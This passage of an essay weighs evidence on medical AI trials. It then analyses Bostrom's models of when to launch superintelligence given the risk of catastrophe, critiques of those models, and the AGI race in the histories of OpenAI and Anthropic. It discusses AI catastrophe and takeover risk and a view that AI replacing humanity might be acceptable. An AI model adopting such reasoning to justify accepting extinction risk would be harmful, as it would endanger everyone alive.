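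Breast screening has much better evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. It did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the ratio of the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18.

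The other results favored AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms among healthy women, and there were fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably conclude from this that it ought to adopt the system, whether or not it saves lives.

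None of this shows how many deaths the system prevents. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and interval cancers brought the totals to about 420 and 355. Because the women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number. Some of the extra 65 were probably dangerous tumors that doctors would otherwise have found later. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding those leads to needless treatment. To learn how many were of each kind, researchers would have to follow the women for much longer and count deaths.

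Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an OpenAI language model that reads clinicians' notes during ordinary medical visits and warns them about possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an early study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

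In a randomized trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool improved patients' health (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms, in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Independent experts judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI, but nobody yet knows whether the tool improved patients' health.

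Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate, but the clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the warning unjustified in 72% of cases. A stronger duty to follow AI advice might have helped these patients, though it would have hurt the patients in Lahore.

The best argument for deploying Penda's tool anyway is its low cost. Running the model cost about four cents per patient. The trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would come to $8 per failure prevented, excluding installation and maintenance. Even a fairly small chance of that benefit could justify the price if the tool is safe. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign of harm, but their trial was too small to rule out rare harms. One of them told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference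 in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people (NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)).

Two newer studies give mixed evidence on whether medical AI improves care. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians worked on difficult rheumatology cases, some with a certified AI tool and others with ordinary search tools. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The AI did cut the time per case from 206 seconds to 94, which could let doctors see more patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a hospital system that automatically calls an emergency team when AI detects that a patient is getting worse. Fewer patients died after hospitals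 introduced it. This is some of the most direct evidence that medical AI saves lives, but it is an association, so other changes in care might explain part of the drop.

AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The study was not randomized, so different patients or heavier workloads could account for some of the decline. If the effect is real, a hospital that tries AI and then switches it off may leave its patients worse off than before. Emanuel and colleagues, however, see doctors' fading skills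 as one more reason to let AI work alone.

### Deploying at once or testing first

Suppose a new tool has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 40% chance of causing 300 deaths a year because it distracts staff or wrongly reassures them. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 300, or 480 lives a year, so deploying it is better than never using it. But if a one-year trial can show which kind of tool it is, a health service can drop a harmful tool and keep a good one, which raises the expected benefit in each later year to 0.6 × 1,000, or 600 lives.

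| Policy | Year 1 | Years 2 to 10 | Total expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to everyone and never check | 480 | 4,320 | 4,800 |
| Keep the tool out of general use during a one-year trial | 0 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Run a one-year trial that treats half the patients | 240 | 5,400 | 5,640 |
| Deploy to everyone and still learn the answer in a year | 480 | 5,400 | 5,880 |

The last policy would be best if it were possible. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether deaths fell because of the tool or because of, say, a mild flu season. Withholding the tool from half of patients for a year results in an expected 240 more deaths than this ideal, but it makes it possible to avoid nine years of harm if the tool is dangerous.

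These numbers also show when testing goes on too long. A trial that treats half the patients is better than deploying without checking only if it takes less than about three years and four months. If nobody outside a very small trial gets the tool in the meantime, the limit is two years. If the tool had more than about an 85% chance of working, deploying it at once would be better than even the one-year trial that treats half the patients. More patients therefore die when a regulator keeps asking for more studies of a tool that very probably works, as Rosenqvist and colleagues argue about impermissible delays.

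The example assumes that a trial gives the right answer, but Penda's experience shows that a trial may not give a clear answer. The example also treats a death the tool causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. Anyone who thinks causing a death is worse has a further reason to test first.

### Urgency and standards of evidence

The philosopher Alex John London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman faced the same choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers registered hundreds of studies within months. Their paper *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* (2020) rejects the idea that an emergency justifies lower scientific standards. One assumption it disputes, in the words of Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, is that "some evidence now, even if flawed" is better than spending more on a demanding study. A flawed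 study uses up patients, staff and money and can leave doctors as uncertain as before. Choosing the right treatment matters even more in an emergency, because many people will get whatever doctors settle on.

They advise health authorities not to recommend or authorize unproven treatments, and to direct patients to trials instead. An extract in *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020) describes trials as a way of "addressing uncertainty without compromising patient interests". If experts don't yet know whether a treatment is better than ordinary care, nobody in the trial gets care that is known to be worse, although some patients miss out on a treatment that turns out to work.

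The pandemic soon supported their view. American regulators authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March 2020 and withdrew the authorization in June. By then RECOVERY, a large, careful British trial that also began in March, had found that the drug did not reduce deaths in hospital. The trial also showed in June, after only about three months, that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

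London and Kimmelman were writing about drugs and vaccines, but AI poses an added difficulty because software changes quickly. Penda's trial enrolled patients in the spring and summer of 2025, and by the time it appeared in a journal a year later, developers had released much better models. A health service that insisted on a full trial of every version might never deploy anything. It could instead keep testing as it deploys. For instance, a hospital group that cannot install a tool everywhere at once can choose at random which hospitals get it first and compare their death rates with the others'. This need not delay the tool for anyone, and repeating it after major updates would show whether the benefits last.

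According to Contagion, London and Kimmelman's first condition for research in a crisis is that it "address key evidence gaps". For medical AI, the largest gap is in evidence about deaths and serious illness. Another study comparing an algorithm with radiologists on old scans would do little to fill it.

### Where there is no doctor

The strongest reply to this demand for evidence is that it assumes patients already have good medical care. Where there is no doctor, an AI only needs to be better than no care, not as good as a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9. Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that withholding generative AI from poorer countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment.

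In a hypothetical district without a clinic, 50 people a year die of treatable illnesses. An AI adviser on a phone would save 15 people a year but kill 5 by wrongly telling them not to make the long journey to a hospital. A doctor would save 35. The AI is much worse than a doctor, but it would still save a net 10 lives a year. A regulator who banned it for falling short of a doctor would be making the wrong comparison, because the district has no doctor. But if the government used the app as an excuse not to send a doctor it could have sent, 25 more people would die each year than if the doctor had come.

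A medical AI tool can also be worse than nothing. Prince and colleagues, who support a duty to provide medical AI, accept that poor care may be worse than none, because it can lead to wrong diagnoses and harmful treatment. And many patients in poor countries do reach a clinic, so for them the right comparison is between AI and the care they already get. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached care.

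Advice can't replace the rest of a health system either. NPR described a Nairobi clinician who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until Penda's tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started him on medication. The tool may have saved his life, but only because she had a specialist to send him to. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI's biggest effect may be on access to care, which the trial did not study.

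The access argument therefore changes what a trial should compare and may justify accepting a less accurate tool, but it doesn't remove the reason for a trial. A government could offer the phone adviser first to a randomly chosen half of its districts without clinics, and count deaths in both halves.

### Why a race matters little here

How much difference an actor makes depends on which of the four duties it faces. American regulators have authorized more than 1,000 AI devices for radiology alone, so a company's refusal to develop another would probably lead to few additional deaths. A hospital's decision matters more to its patients, because they can't look for a better-equipped hospital in an emergency. Regulators can affect patients in many hospitals at once, and American decisions also matter abroad. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* notes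 that other countries have treated them as a "de facto passport" for AI devices. The case for a duty to deploy or approve a proven tool is therefore usually stronger than the case for a duty to invent one.

The argument gains almost nothing from assuming a race to be first. A sepsis alarm in Boston saves the same number of patients whether or not a hospital in Shanghai installed one first. Britain's government wants its health service to be "the most AI-enabled care system in the world", but patients would lose nothing if the service came second with equally good care. A hospital that waits a year can even learn from the mistakes of earlier adopters, though not if every hospital waits. Companies compete to sell medical AI, and this can hurt patients if a firm reaches the market first by skipping a trial.

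Everyone can also follow this duty without defeating its purpose. If every hospital with good evidence for a tool adopts it, patients everywhere benefit, whereas Northland and Southland made each other less safe by both building AGI. If every hospital used the same model, they would all repeat its errors and their doctors might all lose the same skills, but hospitals can reduce these risks by using different systems and having doctors practice without AI.

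A duty to save patients would require a hospital to install the sepsis model if it worked, and would equally require the hospital to remove it if it missed most cases and wore out the staff with false alarms. A hospital can usually run a trial to find out whether it should use a medical AI tool, but nobody can run a trial of the cures that superintelligence might bring.

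## Superintelligence as a cure for ageing and disease: Bostrom's calculation

About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, but nobody can test those cures in advance, so the case for them depends on estimates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth taking to get them. Bostrom responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The heart patient may die on the table, but will die soon without the operation and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds.

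Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts the interests of everyone who might exist later. The difference matters most for extinction. Both perspectives count the loss of the rest of eight billion people's lives, but only the impersonal one also counts the loss of every later generation. Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective for future work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds, and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

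### The simplest model

The first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they can expect 1,400, unless the launch immediately kills everyone, which has probability *x*. Launching therefore gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

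Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, around 0.07% a year. If everyone always faced that rate, the average person would live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007). Both inputs are rough, but small errors in them hardly matter. If people had 50 years left instead of 40, the threshold would still be about 96%.

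The size of the benefit matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. Even a safe launch might not produce the cures. Suppose it had one chance in ten of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40. The average after a safe launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would be 77%. With one chance in a hundred, the threshold would be about 25%.

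A higher life expectancy doesn't make the gamble right, and Bostrom has told a reader that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He notes in his paper that the probability could also stand for the share of people who die. Killing 97% of humanity for certain, to give each survivor 1,400 years, would raise the average from 40 years to 42, and almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology with the same expected death toll. His reply is fair, but it means that the question can't be settled by comparing average life expectancies.

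### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon while the disease gets worse. In Bostrom's second model, *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and research reduces that chance at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m* of 1/40 before the launch, and *n* of 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

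(1 − e^(−*mt*))/*m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*))/*n*

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is greatest when

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

or at once if the formula gives a negative number.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. The first year of research removes about five percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die waiting. Each further year removes less risk. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would remove only about two points, too little to make up for the deaths.

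Bostrom's main table gives the best delay for other cases. The columns show the risk from launching today:

| Yearly fall in risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
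| 50% | Now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | Now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

One entry differs from the original. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the internet forum LessWrong lists 14.3 years, apparently copied from the next cell by mistake, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

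Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress. Fast research makes the launch much safer within a few years, and very slow research is seldom worth waiting for.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting, because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of eight billion. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but only because many people in the model die soon who would really live for decades. At the lower rate, the best delay in the example above is about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 6%. The true best delay is somewhat shorter than 20 years, because the people alive today would age during the wait and more of them would die each year.

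Bostrom adds three refinements. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts them by 3% a year, which favors waiting. Life after superintelligence might be twice as good, which favors speed. And ten extra years may matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390, so he makes the value of *x* years proportional to *x* to the power 0.74. If one ignores discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. In the next table, each column keeps the assumptions of the columns before it:

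| Risk today and yearly fall | Years of life only | 3% discount | Life twice as good | Diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

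In the second row, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on how people value the future. The assumption about diminishing value is also fairly mild. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Someone with the values he assumes would refuse that bet but, without discounting, would accept it if winning multiplied their remaining years by 2.6. Anyone with 40 years left who would refuse a coin flip between living another 104 years and dying at once should want longer delays than these.

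People would disagree about the best launch date even if they agreed about the risk. In the basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live does best if the launch comes in about four months, and someone with 60 years left does best if it comes in nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off favors speed. What he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, favors a later launch. He rejects this view, arguing that extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

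### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In his fuller model, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years at this stage would cut the risk roughly in half. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until AGI exists and then be ready to pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

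This can still mean accepting a lot of risk. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. If developers can't change when AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once it does and launch at a risk of about 20%. If they could create AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26%. The extra risk amounts to about 470 million expected deaths, while about 310 million people would die in the five years saved. The model's best plan is still the faster one, partly because the model assumes a high death rate and partly because it discounts later years.

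Bostrom also considers tests that developers could run during the pause. In the same scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing lowers the risk only if developers are willing to wait when a system fails a test. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to places where developers are less careful, or turn into a permanent ban.

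### What existing people want

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that the calculation leaves out much of what people care about. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that someone asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept to live to 1,000 would probably find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He considers it paternalism to overrule such people on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, and he does not accept paternalism that comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

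On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, and his paper suggests that the two roughly cancel out. This reply deals with children who are already alive. Bostrom said that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

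The wish for humanity to survive would have to be very strong to overturn the result of the simplest model. If people value humanity's survival as much as *V* more years of their own lives, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the threshold becomes 1,360/(1,400 + *V*). For someone who values humanity's survival at 40 years, as much as the rest of their present life, the threshold is still 94%. At 1,400 years it is 49%, and at 14,000 years it is 9%. A defender of Bostrom could say that few people care that much about humanity's future. But many would probably refuse to accept human extinction in exchange for any number of extra years of life, and the formula can't represent that refusal.

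Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, called the paper's moral stance "sociopathic". He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, he said, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Another commenter cited a survey in which people asked directly did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad, so it is unclear how much weight the public would give to extinction.

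Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if they upset anyone. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction openly and told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. But Bostrom presents the comparison with surgery as the right one without adding that it holds only if future people don't count, so readers may easily remember the comparison and forget the condition.

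### Whether the cures would come

The models also leave out important outcomes. One LessWrong commenter suggested that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. For them, a life of 1,400 years could be worse than death. The cures might also reach only the rich. If one survivor in ten got 1,400 years and the others 40, the average would be 176, the same as in the earlier example, but nine people in ten would have risked their lives for no gain.

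Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing, perhaps one that less advanced AI helps to find, would make waiting far less harmful. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 to 18 years if death rates drop to the post-launch level once AGI is available. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and in his main tables he assumes it won't happen. When a commenter proposed cryonics, the preservation of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence. He added that few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. Even so, anyone who says that superintelligence is the only cure for ageing has to show that these safer options will fail, as premise 5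 requires.

### Future generations and the case for delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* took the impersonal perspective and ranked safety above speed. He now summarizes it as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they lower the risk of extinction, because the future could be so large. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of the future's value, the same as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

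The two papers are consistent, because they count different people. Philosophers disagree about whom to count. Person-affecting views usually hold that we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives, and many people find this natural. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against every possible version of these views. Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each get some influence. How much influence it gets matters a lot, because the impersonal stakes are so large that they could easily outweigh everything else.

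The AI researcher Matthew Barnett challenges the impersonal case for delay. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build one. If those systems were conscious and flourished, much of the future's value might survive. Utilitarians are supposed to count everyone's well-being equally, so Barnett argues that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for our own species. He agrees that the death of everyone now alive would be terrible. But existing people could also benefit from faster medical progress, so he thinks speed is better for them if the risk of extinction is low, say below 15%.

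Critics reply that AI systems might not be conscious or might not value anything worthwhile. Barnett answers that they could just as well create more value than humans would, so nobody should assume that a human future is better. His argument is a good challenge to people who appeal to future generations without explaining why those generations must be human. But if we don't know whether an AI civilization would be valuable, we have a reason to wait. People could use the time to study whether AI systems have experiences, and could still hand the future over to them later, whereas nobody can undo extinction. From the impersonal perspective, waiting a few decades would sacrifice very little value.

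### Whether a company must build, or may

Bostrom says that his calculations don't support any particular policy on their own, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A single company has even less control, and it can claim credit for the full 1,400 years only if nobody else would build superintelligence. If its work just brings a successful launch forward by three months, about 15 million more people live to see it. That is about 0.2% of humanity, so raising the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points would cancel the benefit, and nobody can measure a company's effect on the risk that precisely.

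A favorable calculation also wouldn't give the company a right to go ahead, since even a surgeon with good odds needs the patient's consent. A company that launched on its own schedule would be choosing both for people who would rather wait 13 years and for people who have only 10 years left to live. Bostrom told Kulveit that his analysis could inform whoever makes the decision, but his paper doesn't discuss who should make it. Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

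The calculation is more useful as an argument against a permanent ban. If superintelligence could give people centuries of healthy life, never building it would deprive everyone alive of a great deal, and humanity would have at least a pro tanto duty to find out whether anyone can build it safely. Governments and researchers could begin to meet that duty through safety research, without any company hurrying to launch. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the same reasoning also requires whoever first has a working AGI to hold it back for months or years, unless the risk is already very low.

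## AGI and the claim that a careful developer should get there first

Bostrom's advice to pause before launching superintelligence helps only if whoever builds the first AGI is willing to follow it. Some people conclude that a careful developer ought to build it before somebody worse does, since they believe AGI is coming whatever any one company does. The older chemist gives George much the same reason to take the weapons job. But George would keep the zealous candidate out of the job by accepting it, whereas a careful company that starts building AGI doesn't stop its careless rivals from building it too.

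### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. The emails are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit.

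Altman's first email didn't explain why someone else would be better than Google. Musk was mainly worried about power. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. He also feared that Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

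OpenAI's founders planned to spread AI widely so that nobody could monopolize it. Within weeks of the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that this might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term but that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and Musk agreed.

Five years later, some of OpenAI's researchers came to distrust its leaders. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became Anthropic's other founders. In CFR's 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had realized how powerful AI would become as companies spent more on computing, and felt that OpenAI's leadership was not taking the need for care seriously. Two of OpenAI's founders have since started their own AI companies, Musk with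 xAI in 2023 and Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave a reason to build powerful models that does not depend on beating other developers: some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. The company admitted that its research might also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. At about that time, a commenter on *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the field but not lead it, to avoid speeding up the race.

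By November 2026, Amodei was defending a more ambitious strategy. He argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He says Anthropic can lower the risk from everyone's AI through a "Race to the Top", because other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and must match its good practices if they want to hire the best people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

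Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he grants that a leading company has more influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. So a careful developer might lower the risk either by finishing before a careless rival or by making the rival more careful.

### When entering a race lowers the risk

A careful developer that hopes to help by finishing first has to meet four conditions:

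1. It is more careful than its rivals.
2. It stays more careful when care costs it money or its place in the race.
3. It can turn a lead into safety.
4. It does not speed the others up too much.

A developer can satisfy the first three and still do harm. Suppose a careless company working alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company, whose system would carry a 5% risk, then enters and has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose also that only the first system matters, because whoever builds it can stop the second or protect people from it. If neither company hurries, the total risk falls to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10%, or 7.5%.

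If competition makes both companies hurry and adds 3 percentage points to each one's risk, the total risk becomes 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 13%, or 10.5%. The careful company has made things slightly worse, although it is still much safer than its rival. It would leave the total risk unchanged if competition added 2.5 points, which is its chance of finishing first multiplied by the difference between the two companies' risks.

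Other assumptions give a different break-even point:

| Change to the example | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it enters and nobody hurries | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| It has one chance in five of finishing first | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| It is really no more careful than its rival | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| The rival copies practices that cut its own risk by 2 points | 10% | 6.5% | 3.5 points |
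| Its staff would otherwise have cut the rival's risk by 2 points | 8% | 7.5% | 0.5 points |

The fourth row represents Amodei's Race to the Top. If the rival copies enough good practices, entering lowers the risk from 10% to 9.5%, even when competition adds 3 points. A company with no chance of finishing first could still help if its example lowered the rival's risk by more than its competition raised it.

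The last row depends on what the careful company's employees would otherwise do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in November 2025 before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but notes that one has to imagine where its staff would work instead. If many of them would be making OpenAI or Google safer, Anthropic gets less credit for the care they take.

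Each new careful company also helps less than the one before. Suppose a third company entered, as careful as the second, and all three were equally likely to finish first. Leaving aside the effect of hurrying, the risk would fall from 7.5% to 6.7%. The third company would do more harm than good if its entry made everyone hurry enough to add more than about 0.8 percentage points to each company's risk. This weakens the case for founding another laboratory each time people distrust the last one.

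The example also favors entry because it counts only the risk from the first system. If both companies launch and neither can contain the other's system, the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, even if nobody hurries. A careful developer that relies on finishing first must therefore explain how doing so would make a careless rival's later system less dangerous.

### Whether the developer is more careful

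Anthropic can point to sacrifices it has made. It paid for research into what happens inside AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and published the results. It also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months in 2022, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) also cites the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, which went to court.

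These acts are evidence that Anthropic is more careful than some competitors, but a much better attitude to safety may reduce the risk only slightly. Anthropic's attitude to safety makes Carlsmith more comfortable working there than he would be at some of its rivals. He also thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He describes the plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem in time. If the careful company's risk were 9% and the careless one's 10%, the break-even point would be only half a percentage point.

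OpenAI's history is a reason not to treat a founder's sincerity as evidence that a developer will be careful. Musk told its first employees that they had "right on our side", and a few years later some of its most senior researchers left because they doubted that its leaders were careful enough. The researchers who left may be right that they would be more careful, but their sincerity isn't evidence of it either.

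### Whether care survives competition

Staying at the front of the field costs far more than OpenAI's founders expected. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI later wrote that it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The founders had presented freedom from any duty to earn profits as a safeguard, but in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to attract investors.

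Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better-documented case. In the first version, from September 2023, the company said which safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of ability, and that it would pause if it couldn't put them in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that there was always an exception in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of those levels without equivalent safeguards.

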